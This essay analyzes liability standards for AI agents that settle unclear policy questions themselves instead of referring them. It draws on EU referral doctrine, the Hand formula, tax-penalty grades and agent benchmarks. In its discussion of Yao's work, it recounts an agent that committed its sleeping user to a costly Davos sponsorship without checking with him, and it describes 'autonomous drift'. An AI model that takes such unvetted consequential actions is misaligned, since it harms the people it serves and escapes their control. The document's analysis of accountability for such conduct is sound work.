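# Fault standards for an AI agent's failure to escalate an interpretive question

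## When an AI agent answers a policy question it should have referred

Organizations have begun to use AI agents, programs that run on language models and can take actions as well as answer questions, to apply their written rules on matters such as refunds, expense claims and bookings. When the wording of a rule does not settle a case, the agent can choose an interpretation and act on it, or refer the question to whoever has authority over the rule. If the agent acts on its own interpretation and that person or a court later rejects it, somebody has usually already lost money. A fault standard is the test for whether anyone is responsible for the loss.

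Take a retailer whose refund agent works under the rule "refunds within 30 days of delivery". A customer's order came in two parcels. The first arrived on 3 March with a $400 coffee machine in it, the second on 12 March with the grinder. On 8 April the customer asks to return the machine. Counted from the first parcel, the window closed on 2 April; counted from the second, it stays open until 11 April. Asking the returns manager which date counts would cost $40 in staff time and delay. Refusing a refund that the rule in fact allows would cost the customer $400. (Both are made-up round numbers.)

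The drafter could have settled this in half a sentence. EU consumer law settles it for the 14-day right to withdraw from a purchase. When an order contains several goods, the period starts when the last one arrives, according to *14 days to withdraw*, a guide from europe-consommateurs.eu. That period ended on 26 March for this customer, who can now rely only on the retailer's own promise. An agent might use the EU rule to argue for the later date. It might equally reason that the customer had the machine in hand on 3 March and that 30 days is long enough to try it.

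AI agents often reach different outcomes when a policy is unclear. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 400 return requests around unclear passages in Amazon's returns policy and gave them to four language models acting as service agents. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Across all models, 16% of conversations ended with a referral to a human. Two runs of the same model on the same scenario matched between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model, though some of that variation comes from the simulated customer. The models included GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact rates may not hold today. But two human annotators who saw only the tasks and the policies also disagreed substantially, which suggests that unclear rules cause much of the disagreement.

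### Meaning, fact and the people involved

The two-parcel case raises an interpretive question, which is a question about what a rule means. Everybody agrees on the dates, but nobody has settled whether "delivery" means the arrival of the item or of the whole order. An agent makes a referral when it passes such a question to the person with authority over the rule before acting. If it settles the question without asking, that is a non-referral.

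Suppose instead that the courier's record of the second parcel were missing. The returns manager's authority could not resolve that factual doubt. The agent would need a tracking number or a photograph of the doorstep. In practice, the two kinds of doubt occur together. Amazon's policy requires goods to be in "original or unused condition", a phrase that Borkakoty and colleagues list as vague. Whether the customer has brewed a coffee is a question of fact, but deciding whether one coffee makes the machine "used" requires interpreting the policy. An agent that treats the whole matter as factual will make that interpretation without noticing.

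Three parties are involved besides the agent. The policy owner is the person or body with authority to say what the policy means, here the returns manager. The deployer is the party that puts the agent to work, here the retailer. It writes the agent's instructions, connects the agent to the refund system and decides whether the agent can put questions to the policy owner. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. These roles can overlap or be separate. This retailer employs its own policy owner, but an online marketplace might own the refund rule while an independent seller runs the agent.

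A policy needs an owner because its text can differ from what the organization wants. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes an agent that revises its understanding of a policy from experience and developers' feedback. On tasks where the text differed from the actual requirement, the method closed up to 82% of the gap to a human oracle. But a developer's correction settles what a refund rule means only if the policy owner endorses it.

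The deployer often determines whether the agent faces the question at all. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the airline and retail policies in a widely used test of customer-service agents, looking for points where a competent agent could defend more than one action. The airline policy had 15 such points and the retail policy had two. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on one of these points. None of the 114 retail tasks did, because the retail software rejected the disputed actions before an agent could choose between readings. With only two domains, Cao could not separate the effect of simpler rules from that of stricter software. Still, if a refund system computed the deadline itself, whoever wrote the code would decide the two-parcel question instead of the agent.

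### The acte clair threshold

An agent that referred every question would be useless, so it must be allowed to proceed without referring when the answer is clear enough. European courts have argued for decades over how clear the answer must be. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets national courts ask the Court of Justice what EU law means, and requires courts of last instance, whose decisions cannot be appealed, to ask.

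The leading case on the limits of the duty to refer arose when Italian wool importers contested a health inspection levy, arguing that a Community regulation on animal products forbade it. The Ministry of Health replied that wool so obviously fell outside the regulation that Italy's Court of Cassation did not need to consult the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Court of Cassation then asked the Court of Justice whether an obvious answer was a valid reason not to refer a question.

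It was, within limits. The Court of Justice, in *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), allowed three exceptions to the duty to refer:

- The question is irrelevant, because no answer to it could change the outcome.
- The Court of Justice has already answered it.
- The answer is so obvious "as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt".

Lawyers know the case as CILFIT. Valutytė (2012), in *State Liability for the Infringement of the Obligation to Refer*, gives the usual French labels, *acte éclairé* for a point the Court has already interpreted and *acte clair* for an obvious one. For an AI agent, the *acte clair* threshold is how clear a rule must be before the agent may apply it without referring it.

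Under CILFIT, a national court must be satisfied that judges in the other member states and at the Court of Justice of the European Union would find the answer "equally obvious", so a judge's own certainty is not enough. The court must also allow for the several language versions of EU law, its peculiar vocabulary and its purposes. Later rulings adjusted this test. A second possible reading does not by itself create reasonable doubt, according to the Court of Justice's press release *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), but a court that knows of conflicting decisions must be "particularly vigilant". In March 2026 the Court of Justice held in *Case C-767/23, Remling* (2026) that a court of last instance which relies on an exception to the duty to refer must give specific and concrete reasons. A few words can be enough if the question is irrelevant, and a citation may be enough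 if the Court of Justice has already answered it, but a claim that the answer is obvious generally needs more explanation. This is a real burden for the Dutch court in that case, which had decided 11,047 immigration appeals on the merits between 2020 and 2023, 85% of them with summary reasons.

The exceptions apply fairly directly to the refund agent. If the customer had written on 20 March, the request would have been in time on either reading, so the question would not have mattered. If the returns manager had already issued guidance on split deliveries, the agent could have followed it. If everything had come in one parcel, the starting date would have been obvious. On 8 April, with two parcels and no guidance, none of these exceptions applies. The "equally obvious" test also lets an agent check whether other agents, other staff and the returns manager would all read the rule the same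 way, which is a better check than its own confidence. Given how often the models in DRIP-R disagreed, an agent should not assume that they would.

Borrowing the acte clair test from CILFIT calls for two cautions. First, decision-makers who judge for themselves whether a question is clear enough to answer may apply the test loosely. Fahringer (2023) argues in a master's thesis, *The License to Kill Uniformity?*, that national courts have frequently used the doctrine to settle unclear and contentious points without referring them to the Court of Justice. Second, CILFIT protects the uniformity of EU law and takes no account of what a referral costs. A $5 refund under a hopelessly unclear rule would fail the test, but it would not be sensible to spend $40 on getting the answer right.

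*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a formula for when an agent should refer a question. If a referral costs *c*ₗ and a wrong action costs *c*w, the cheapest policy is to refer whenever the agent's confidence in its answer is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*w. If a referral costs $40 and a mistake costs $400, the threshold is 90%. The formula assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, so that answers it holds at 85% are right 85% of the time. It also assumes that one person pays both costs. In the refund case, the retailer pays for the referral and the customer pays for the mistake, so a retailer that looked only at its own budget would never refer. Liability is one way to make the retailer take the customer's $400 loss into account.

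### Four cases

When an agent settles an interpretive question itself, there are four possible cases, depending on whether it should have referred the question and whether it read the rule correctly.

| | Read the rule rightly | Read the rule wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Should have referred** | Lucky answer | Avoidable error |
| **Did not need to refer** | Sound answer | Blameless error |

In the everyday case, a customer who received a single parcel makes a return request on day 45, and the agent is right to refuse it. An error would be blameless if the returns manager had issued guidance starting the return period at the first parcel, the agent had followed it, and a court had later rejected that reading. The agent would have had no reason to ask, but the customer would still have lost $400.

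The top row is harder. With two parcels and no guidance, the agent refuses the refund on 8 April. If the returns manager later decides that the first parcel counts, the refusal was a lucky answer. If the manager decides that the second counts, it was an avoidable error, even though the agent did the same thing. An agent that goes ahead at an accurate 85% confidence, below the 90% threshold, will give 85 lucky answers for every 15 avoidable errors, so a standard that responds only to losses will miss 85% of its failures to refer.

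The columns are also less clear-cut than they look. A reading counts as wrong if the policy owner or a court later rejects it, but many rejected readings were reasonable. In the airline test that Cao audited, a clause provided for compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The agents consistently treated the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the compensation. The official answer key took the lenient view, so the agents passed one run in 24 on the two tasks that involved the clause. Cao regards both readings as defensible. Whether a reading turned out to be right or wrong therefore doesn't by itself show whether the agent should have referred the question.

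A fault standard therefore has to specify which of the four cases it penalizes. The three main candidates differ on exactly this.

Strict liability is responsibility for a loss whether or not anyone was careless. The customer has to show that the agent's reading was wrong and that it cost $400, but not that the agent should have referred the question. Avoidable and blameless errors both lead to payment. Lucky and sound answers do not, because they cause no loss, so even this standard does not penalize an agent that should have referred a question but happened to answer it correctly.

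The negligence standard assigns responsibility only for avoidable errors, where reasonable care would have led to a referral. Somebody must reconstruct what information the agent had on 8 April and compare its conduct with a benchmark, which might be a careful clerk, a careful agent or the 90% threshold. The choice of benchmark largely determines which of the table's two rows an error falls into.

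The manifest-error standard is narrower and assigns responsibility only where the failure to refer was a clear and inexcusable mistake. The name echoes the EU damages cases. *State Liability for Judicial Breaches of European Community Law* recounts that in those cases a state pays for a top court's decision only if the court "manifestly infringed the applicable law". The standard is met if the agent had instructions to send split deliveries to the returns manager and refused the refund anyway. If the agent only misjudged a close question, the customer bears the loss.

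### Who is judging, and who pays

Liability to outsiders is separate from accountability inside an organization. The customer who sues for $400 has a claim only if there was a loss, but the retailer can review all four cases. It can count an answer that was right only by luck against the agent and rewrite the instructions before the same conduct produces an avoidable error. It can also act on needless referrals, which no customer will sue over. Nor does the retailer have to use the court's standard. It might refund every customer hurt by a wrong reading, without argument, and still judge the agent's configuration by whether a careful operator would have set it up that way. A duty to give reasons like the one in *Remling* suits internal review well, because a reviewer can check the reasons for a non-referral without waiting to learn whether the reading was right.

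The choice of standard also doesn't determine who pays. The agent has no money, so the deployer, the developer or the policy owner's organization must pay, and the law can apply any of the standards to any of them. A legal system could hold the retailer strictly liable to the customer and let the retailer recover from the developer only for negligence. Vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer answer for an employee's wrongs, already separates the two issues for human staff, since a court looks at the clerk's conduct to decide whether there was a wrong but makes the employer pay for it.

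## The case for strict liability

Strict liability can attach either to the loss, as described above, or to the failure to ask. In the second, breach-based version, the retailer is in breach whenever its agent fails to refer an open question, even if the agent read the rule correctly.

If the agent answers an open question without referring it and happens to be right, the retailer therefore owes nothing under the loss-based version but has committed a breach under the other. The results are reversed if the agent followed guidance that a court later rejected. The customer still gets $400 under the loss-based version, but there is no breach under the other because the agent had no open question to refer.

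Lawyers usually use "strict liability" to mean the loss-based version, and most arguments for it concern compensation. The breach-based version suits a regulator or an internal reviewer.

### What the customer has to prove

A customer who sues for negligence must show what a careful agent would have done on 8 April. The evidence is the agent's instructions, its logs and the version of the model it ran on, which the retailer or the developer holds. Running the agent again may not help, since Borkakoty and colleagues found that the same model often reached different outcomes on the same return request. Under loss-based strict liability, the customer needs only the delivery records, the refusal and a ruling that the second parcel counted. This could decide whether the customer sues at all, because an expert on language models would cost more than the $400 claim.

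Legal scholars also point to foreseeability. Negligence generally covers only harm that a defendant could have foreseen, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that users often cannot foresee the decisions an agent makes after a single prompt. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that developers likewise cannot predict which particular mistake a model will make. Foreseeability is less of an obstacle for interpretive questions. A retailer may not know how its agent will count the days, but it can easily predict that some orders will arrive in two parcels. Yao accepts that foreseeing a type of failure can establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide fault between several parties. The problem of proof is therefore the better reason for strict liability here.

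### How much to delegate

The main economic argument comes from Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. His model separates how carefully people act, *x*, from how much of the activity they do, *y*. A careful driver can still drive a great many miles. Each unit of activity causes an expected loss *l*(*x*), which falls as care increases. The activity is worth *a*(*x*, *y*) to the person doing it, after the cost of taking care. The best outcome for everyone together is the one that maximizes

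*a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* · *l*(*x*).

A strictly liable driver pays for all the accidents, so this expression is also the driver's own payoff, and the driver chooses the right amount of care and driving. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for accidents and considers only *a*. Such a driver will take a trip even if it is worth less than the risk it creates for pedestrians.

For the retailer, the activity level is the number of policy decisions it hands to the agent. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the agent handles a return request for $3 less than a trained clerk would but, even with careful settings, makes one more misreading per 100 requests, and that each misreading costs a customer $400. Using the agent then saves $3 per request and adds $4 of expected loss. A retailer that is liable only for negligence will use the agent anyway, because it keeps the $3 while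 its customers bear the $4. A strictly liable retailer would have to pay the $4, so it would leave these requests to the clerk or give the agent only the simple ones.

A court could in theory treat excessive delegation as negligence. Shavell doubts that courts are equipped to judge when an activity is excessive, since they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much a firm ought to produce. Deciding what share of refunds a retailer should automate looks no easier.

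Shavell's point applies to more than the amount of activity. People tend to choose badly on anything the standard of care leaves out, such as a firm's research into safety technology, which is his example. For an AI agent, the most likely omission is the drafting of the policy. If a court asks only whether the agent should have referred the question, a retailer whose agent refers carefully has little legal reason to add the half sentence that would settle split deliveries. Under strict liability, the retailer pays for every wrong reading of the unclear rule. This may be the best argument for strict liability for AI agents, because rewriting a rule is often much cheaper than improving an agent.

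The argument has limits, some of which Shavell sets out himself. His comparison most clearly favours strict liability when the victims are strangers. When they are customers who know the risk of a loss, they treat it as part of the price, so a negligence rule is also efficient, but this doesn't hold if they misjudge the risk. Few people buying a coffee machine will know how the retailer's agent counts days after a split delivery, so customers in the refund case probably do misjudge it.

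Customers can also affect the size of the loss. Shavell finds that they have no reason to take care if they are compensated whatever they do, so strict liability needs a defence for cases where the victim was careless. The retailer might use that defence against a customer who ignored an offer to have the manager review the refusal. Strict liability also depends on money being able to make up for the harm. Money can make up for a lost refund, but it may not be enough if an agent misreads a hospital's rules and turns away a patient.

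Shavell's model also leaves out legal costs and assumes that nobody minds risk. He concedes that it does not explain why negligence is the dominant rule in Anglo-American and Western European law, and mentions the social cost of additional disputes as one consideration. That cost could be large if every misread refund rule supported a claim, though each claim should be simpler to decide.

Rizzo prefers strict liability for nearly the opposite reason. In a 1980 article summarized in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he argues that tort law should stop aiming at efficiency, because uncertainty and technological change make it impossible to achieve. This argument has some force for AI agents, because a court could spend two years working out what a careful agent would have done, and by then nobody might be using the model it described.

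### How legal scholars apply it to AI agents

Existing law would not obviously make the retailer strictly liable. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticizes the second requirement. That requirement would exclude AI agents once most retailers used them, which is when misreadings would be most numerous. Even without it, the activity would still have to be dangerous, and processing refunds is hardly dangerous in the way that keeping a tiger is. As Yao describes it, California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. The law doesn't relieve the claimant of proving fault.

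Proposals differ on how far strict liability should extend to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others and holds that those who choose to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences. The paper suggests that a comparable rule could cover the organizations that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A misreading of an unclear refund rule is foreseeable enough to fall under such a rule. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues instead that agents become more like services than products as they gain autonomy, and that negligence, perhaps combined with vicarious liability, may then suit them better.

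Yao would make the liability rule depend on how the person and the agent worked together. He applies strict product liability, among other doctrines, to "autonomous drift", where an agent changes its goals or takes unvetted actions without checking with the user. Where the person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, he looks instead to the rules on independent contractors, which depend on who controlled the work.

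One of Yao's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent stayed within its task. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organizers he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats this as a case of joint planning and asks whether the sponsorship was part of a shared plan or a route the agent chose without presenting it to the user. That question is close to whether the agent should have made a referral. The refund agent is harder to classify. Its assigned job is deciding returns, which points to joint planning, but refusing the refund without checking an open question looks more like drift.

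### Commission v France

A French dividend tax case is an example of the breach-based version in EU law. France taxed dividends that parent companies passed on to their shareholders. It gave a credit against the tax if the money came from a French subsidiary, but not if it came from one elsewhere in the EU. The hotel group Accor asked for its tax back in 2001. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in 2011 that the difference in treatment was unlawful.

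When the Conseil d'État worked out the repayments, it faced a question it had not referred to the Court of Justice. Sometimes the foreign subsidiary had paid no tax on the profits, but a company it owned had. In December 2012 the Conseil d'État decided that this lower-level tax did not count towards the refund. A few weeks earlier, in *Test Claimants in the FII Group Litigation*, a case about a British tax, the Court of Justice had given a ruling that supported the opposite answer. The Conseil d'État considered the British system different enough not to follow that ruling, and did not ask the Court of Justice whether it agreed.

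The European Commission took France to court. In *Commission v France*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) held that the lower-level tax did count. It also held that the Conseil d'État should have referred the question, for two reasons. First, the Conseil d'État could not have been certain that its view of the British case would be equally obvious to the Court of Justice. Second, its reading contradicted the one the Court of Justice was now adopting, which implied that reasonable doubt could not be ruled out in 2012. France had argued that the difficulties were factual and that the answers followed clearly from earlier cases.

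The judgment does not discuss how carefully the Conseil d'État had considered the matter. Its legal adviser had discussed the British case and explained why she thought it was different, as *A Dialogue of Unequals* (2019) recounts in a note on the judgment. The Conseil d'État also got no credit for having referred the original question. The note contrasts this with *Köbler*, a 2003 damages case in which the law's lack of clarity seemed to make the national court's error less serious. In *Commission v France*, the failure to refer was a breach because the law was in doubt.

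The consequences were mild. The Court of Justice declared that France had breached its obligations, but it dismissed the Commission's other complaints, left each side to pay its own costs and awarded the companies nothing. Under EU law, it is fairly easy to obtain a declaration of breach, but damages depend on a stricter test. In 2022, in a separate tax dispute brought by a company called Kermadec, the Conseil d'État held that a failure to refer is one factor in a damages claim but not a ground for liability by itself.

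The Conseil d'État had also misread the law, so the case isn't a pure example of the breach-based version. The duty to refer depends on whether there was reasonable doubt, so in principle it would have applied even if the Conseil d'État had been right by luck. But the Court of Justice would then have lacked its second reason.

### Objections

That second reason is open to the objection that, if disagreement in 2018 proves there was doubt in 2012, every wrong reading becomes a failure to refer and no error can be blameless. *A Dialogue of Unequals* calls a similar argument by the Commission "somewhat circular". The finding could have rested on what was known at the time, since the British ruling already existed and French scholars had suggested as early as 2009 that this question should go to the Court of Justice. A reviewer applying the breach-based version to an AI agent should likewise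 use only evidence that was available when the agent acted, such as missing guidance or earlier disagreements among staff.

The loss-based version has a related problem. When the agent refused the refund on 8 April, "within 30 days of delivery" may have had no settled meaning for split orders. If the manager decides on 20 April that the 30 days run from the last parcel, the retailer has to pay because its agent failed to match an answer that did not yet exist. Supporters can reply that somebody has to bear the $400 cost of an incomplete rule, and that it should be the retailer because only the retailer could have completed the rule. On this view, the payment is not a punishment for misreading it.

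I find this convincing when the retailer owns the rule, but less so when an independent seller runs the agent under a marketplace's policy and the marketplace decides afterwards what the policy meant. The opposite risk is that the returns manager, who works for the retailer, might rule that the first parcel counts in order to avoid the payment. So in a dispute with a customer, a court or another independent body needs to make the final decision on which reading was wrong.

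Even then, people can disagree about what "wrong" means. One court might call a reading wrong whenever it differs from the final ruling. Another might accept any reading that a sensible person could have adopted, as Cao would for the airline compensation clause. The second court could still call its rule strict liability, but the rule would depend on a test of reasonableness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* notes a similar problem in product liability, where the inquiry into a defective design can resemble negligence. The breach-based version has the same weakness, because somebody must decide whether the question was open. The loss-based version can avoid it by defining a wrong reading as any reading that the final ruling rejects. The parties may still argue about what the rule means, but under a negligence standard they would argue about both that and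 care.

A strictly liable party may still refer too many questions. In Shavell's model, whoever causes the harm pays for both the harm and the precautions against it. The retailer is in that position if its own manager answers the questions. An independent seller on a marketplace might not be, because every referral would protect the seller while the marketplace's staff did the work and the customer waited. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running AI agents on blockchains, predicts that operators who bear full liability will keep their agents under tight control, and regards this as a waste of the agents' potential. Shavell's argument supports some of that caution, but the caution becomes excessive when others bear the burden of it.

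The breach-based version makes this worse because, like the CILFIT test, it ignores the size of the loss. If only $5 were at stake, the loss-based version would give a retailer no reason to pay for a referral, but the breach-based version would still require one. National judges have made a similar complaint about the duty to refer. After *Commission v France*, the president of the Conseil d'État's litigation section objected that supreme courts should not be confined to "interpreting the obvious".

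A marketplace could partly solve the problem by charging sellers for each referral. If the fee matched the cost of staff time, the seller would have to weigh that cost against the risk of a wrong reading, as the retailer does. The fee would also need to reflect the customer's wait, which is harder to price.

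## The case for a negligence standard

A marketplace that charges for referrals makes its sellers compare the price of asking with the risk of a wrong reading. A court applying a negligence standard makes the same comparison afterwards. The retailer covers the customer's $400 loss if asking the returns manager on 8 April was worth the trouble and the agent didn't ask, but the customer bears the loss if asking wasn't worth the trouble, even though the reading was wrong.

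This spares a retailer liability if its agent followed the manager's guidance until a court rejected it. It also lets an agent settle trivial questions for itself, which breach-based strict liability does not. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the technology lawyer Nanda Min Htin adds that strict liability for remote, unforeseeable risks discourages innovation and could stifle open-source development. This argument is weaker in the refund case, since any retailer can foresee a split delivery. Htin's other argument, that AI systems change after release, fits the case better. A duty of care can require a deployer to keep monitoring them, whereas a test for defects is applied to the product only once.

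### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand (1947) set out the usual test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, while deciding who should pay for a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew working among moored barges in New York Harbor let six of them break adrift. One, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, who looked after the *Anna C*, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

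Earlier cases did not say clearly whether his absence was a fault. Hand's own court had blamed one bargee who went ashore for breakfast, but not another who left from 9 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on his own business. Hand concluded that there could be no general rule, because the owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the size *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of taking precautions. An owner who takes no precautions is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. In a crowded wartime harbour, the owner therefore had to have somebody aboard during daylight working hours. Hand remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and left open whether somebody also had to be aboard at night.

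For the refund agent, the precaution is a referral, which costs *c*. If the agent is confident to degree *p* that its reading is right, the probability of a mistake is 1 − *p*, and a mistake costs *w*. The agent should therefore refer when

(1 − *p*) · *w* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

If a referral costs $40 and a mistake costs $400, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 90%. At 85% confidence, the expected loss from not asking is $60, so the agent should ask, while at 95% the expected loss is only $20 and asking would waste money.

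DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected loss, provided the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated. With any other threshold, the agent would either decide some questions it should escalate or escalate some it should decide.

The second theorem covers an agent whose confidence is off by a fixed amount. If the agent is 10 points too confident, it reports 90% when it is right 80% of the time, so in practice it stops asking at 80%. On a question where its true accuracy is 82%, it will accept an expected loss of $72 to save $40. The larger the bias in either direction, the higher the expected cost. So a court can't accept "the agent was 92% sure" as proof of care without evidence of how often the agent is right when it reports 92%.

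The model also assumes that both costs are known and that a referral settles the question, but a court may later reject the manager's answer too. If the manager's answer has a probability *q* of standing, a referral saves only (*q* − *p*) · *w*, and the threshold drops to *q* − *c*/*w*. With *q* at 0.95, the refund agent needs to ask only when its confidence is below 85%.

Under a negligence standard, the customer must show that a referral would have changed the outcome. *Carroll Towing* applied the same reasoning to a bargee's absence. Hand let the barge's owner recover the collision damage in full, because the tug's people would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the moorings. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, because a bargee on board would have found the leak and called the tugs, which carried pumps. Similarly, if the manager would have confirmed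 the refusal and only a court later disagreed, the failure to ask did not cause the customer's loss.

### One reading for fifty customers

So far the agent has had one customer. Suppose instead that its reading of "delivery" will decide the returns of 50 customers, each with $400 at stake. One referral still costs $40, but a wrong reading now costs $20,000. The threshold becomes

1 − 40/(50 × 400) = 0.998.

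An agent may also need to ask about small sums when the same doubt affects many transactions. If it affects 50 refunds of $5, $250 is at stake, and the agent should ask unless it is at least 84% confident.

A threshold of 99.8% is too fine for practical use, because a retailer would have to check many hundreds of past readings to tell an agent that is right 99.8% of the time from one that is right 99%. The agent should instead refer any recurring question that the manager has not already answered, unless the wording is plain. This brings the negligence standard close to the *acte clair* threshold in EU law. The CILFIT test does not account for the burden of asking, but a supreme court's reading will guide many later cases, so near-certainty may be the right requirement for such a court even when that burden is considered.

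The 99.8% threshold depends on the manager's answer reaching all 50 cases. If the retailer keeps no record of the answer, the agent has to spend $40 to ask each time, and the threshold goes back to 90%. A court should not let the retailer benefit from that failure, because keeping a record is itself an easy precaution. The 99.8% threshold also assumes that nobody notices the mistake. If the fifth customer complains and the manager corrects the reading, only $2,000 was at stake and the threshold is 98%.

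The same calculation applies to an inconsistent agent. It might misread the rule for only ten of 50 customers, but expected losses still add up across customers, and one recorded answer prevents them.

An agent dealing with one customer may be unable to know about the other 49, but the retailer knows how many of its orders ship in two parcels. The retailer therefore looks careless for letting the agent settle the question 50 times, even though an agent that went ahead at 95% confidence can look careful in a single conversation.

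### Careful by whose standard?

The Hand formula doesn't specify whose confidence *p* should be. A court could use a careful employee's confidence or a well-built agent's, or it could instead look at how carefully the deployer set the agent up.

The employee is the most familiar benchmark, and it matches what customers could expect before the retailer automated its returns desk. But a clerk may remember how the manager handled split deliveries last Christmas, and can ask across the room for much less than $40. An agent can read the whole policy and the EU rules in seconds, but has no information about past practice unless somebody wrote it down. The clerk's standard would excuse the agent for missing a document it could easily have checked. Clerks also disagree about unclear rules, as the human annotators in DRIP-R did, but this matters less than it seems to because the court has to decide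 whether a careful clerk would have asked, not which date the clerk would have picked.

Comparing the agent with others of its generation takes account of what was technically possible. A court could even give several of them the same request. But these agents may share a flaw. The models in DRIP-R rarely referred unclear requests to a human, and *Act or Escalate?* reports that models differ widely in how readily they escalate. An average over such agents would show what is common, not whether it is careful. "Well-built" therefore needs an independent meaning, such as referring questions to a human at roughly the confidence threshold that the Hand formula gives. The comparison also needs a date, or a model released in 2026 could make one from 2025 look negligent.

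Under the third yardstick, the court looks at what the retailer did before 8 April. It asks whether the retailer told the agent how to handle unclear rules, whether the agent could reach the manager, whether anyone tested the agent on a split delivery, and whether anyone saved the manager's earlier answers. Documents can settle most of this. Htin favours this approach and would turn the burden *B* from an abstract standard into a set of processes that a court can check.

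Those processes have to work for the people who use them. Htin recounts a 2016 experiment in which a robot that had already malfunctioned guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and passed up a clearly marked safe route. A returns manager who sees the agent's proposed reading next to an "approve" button might be just as trusting. Htin describes a remedy from criminal sentencing, where a system might require judges to enter their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. Similarly, the returns manager would choose a date before seeing the agent's choice.

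For recurring questions, the deployer's care is the most useful of the three yardsticks, because the deployer knows how often a question comes up and controls how it reaches the manager. But even a well-configured agent will sometimes miss an open question, and a customer who cannot show a fault in the configuration then has no claim against the retailer under this yardstick.

### Yao's "Reasonable Agent"

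Yao proposes a standard of care for developers that depends on the design of the system. A developer would meet his "Reasonable Agent" standard by building in four things:

- Constraint verification gates. Before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for confirmation.
- Epistemic transparency. The agent shows its confidence, its sources and any doubts when somebody may rely on its recommendation.
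- Runtime grounding. The agent checks periodically that it is still pursuing what the user asked for, especially over long tasks.
- Forensic logging. Whoever controls the records keeps tamper-evident logs of instructions, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already need approval for some commands and network requests. Those controls address technical risk. A refund agent built the same way might need permission to run a program but not to decide what "delivery" means.

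His gates would catch the refusal on 8 April because it affects a third party and has legal consequences. They would also catch a refusal on day 45 for an order that came in one parcel, where nobody needs to ask. The gates depend on the stakes, not on how unclear the rule is, so a standard for interpretive questions would need to combine them with the doubt that the second element reveals. A court would still have to decide how much doubt should trigger a referral. It can confirm from the code that a gate exists, but not that the developer set it at a sensible level.

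Yao would have courts rely mainly on the logs to examine the step that caused the harm and check four things: whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In the refund case, the first three are easy to establish because the retailer told the agent to process returns, and refusing a late one is part of that job. The dispute is about the fourth, so the log should also show which clause the agent applied, what guidance it searched for, and whether it identified the second possible date.

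In Yao's scheme, a user who knowingly turns off confirmations by putting an agent into an autonomous mode takes on more of the fault, but that choice doesn't excuse a design that allows legally consequential acts without specific safeguards. Yao acknowledges that nobody has compared the framework with actual court outcomes, and that people may get used to clicking through confirmations or find displays of uncertainty overwhelming.

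### How tax law grades doubtful readings

US tax law has dealt for decades with people who settle interpretive questions themselves, because taxpayers usually apply the tax code without first asking the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If their reading is wrong, they owe the missing tax, however careful they were. They may also owe a penalty, generally 20% of the shortfall, depending on how well supported their reading was.

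Suppose an individual taxpayer reports $50,000 of tax when the correct figure is $60,000. The $10,000 shortfall counts as substantial because it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, so the penalty is $2,000. The taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing "substantial authority", which means that the legal sources in favour are substantial in relation to those against. The regulation, in the eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, sets this standard below a 50% chance of success and allows two conflicting readings to both meet it.

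The next grade down is a "reasonable basis". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Negligence or disregard of rules or regulations* (2011) calls this a "relatively high standard" that a "merely arguable" position does not meet, and the IRS's staff handbook *Return Related Penalties* (2026) still describes it as relatively high. A reading with a reasonable basis is not negligent, but if it lacks substantial authority, the taxpayer must disclose the position to the IRS, normally on a dedicated form, to avoid the penalty for a substantial shortfall.

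The regulations give no percentages for these two grades, so the table uses practitioners' figures from the Federal Bar Association's *Tax Return Positions, Penalties, and Penalty Defenses* (2022). The table covers ordinary items with a substantial shortfall. It excludes tax shelters, positions that contradict a regulation or ruling, and the separate defence of reasonable cause and good faith.

| Support for the reading | Practitioners' minimum chance of success | Penalty if not disclosed | Penalty if disclosed |
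|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial authority | 40% | No | No |
| Reasonable basis only | 20% | Yes | No |
| Less than a reasonable basis | None | Yes | Yes |

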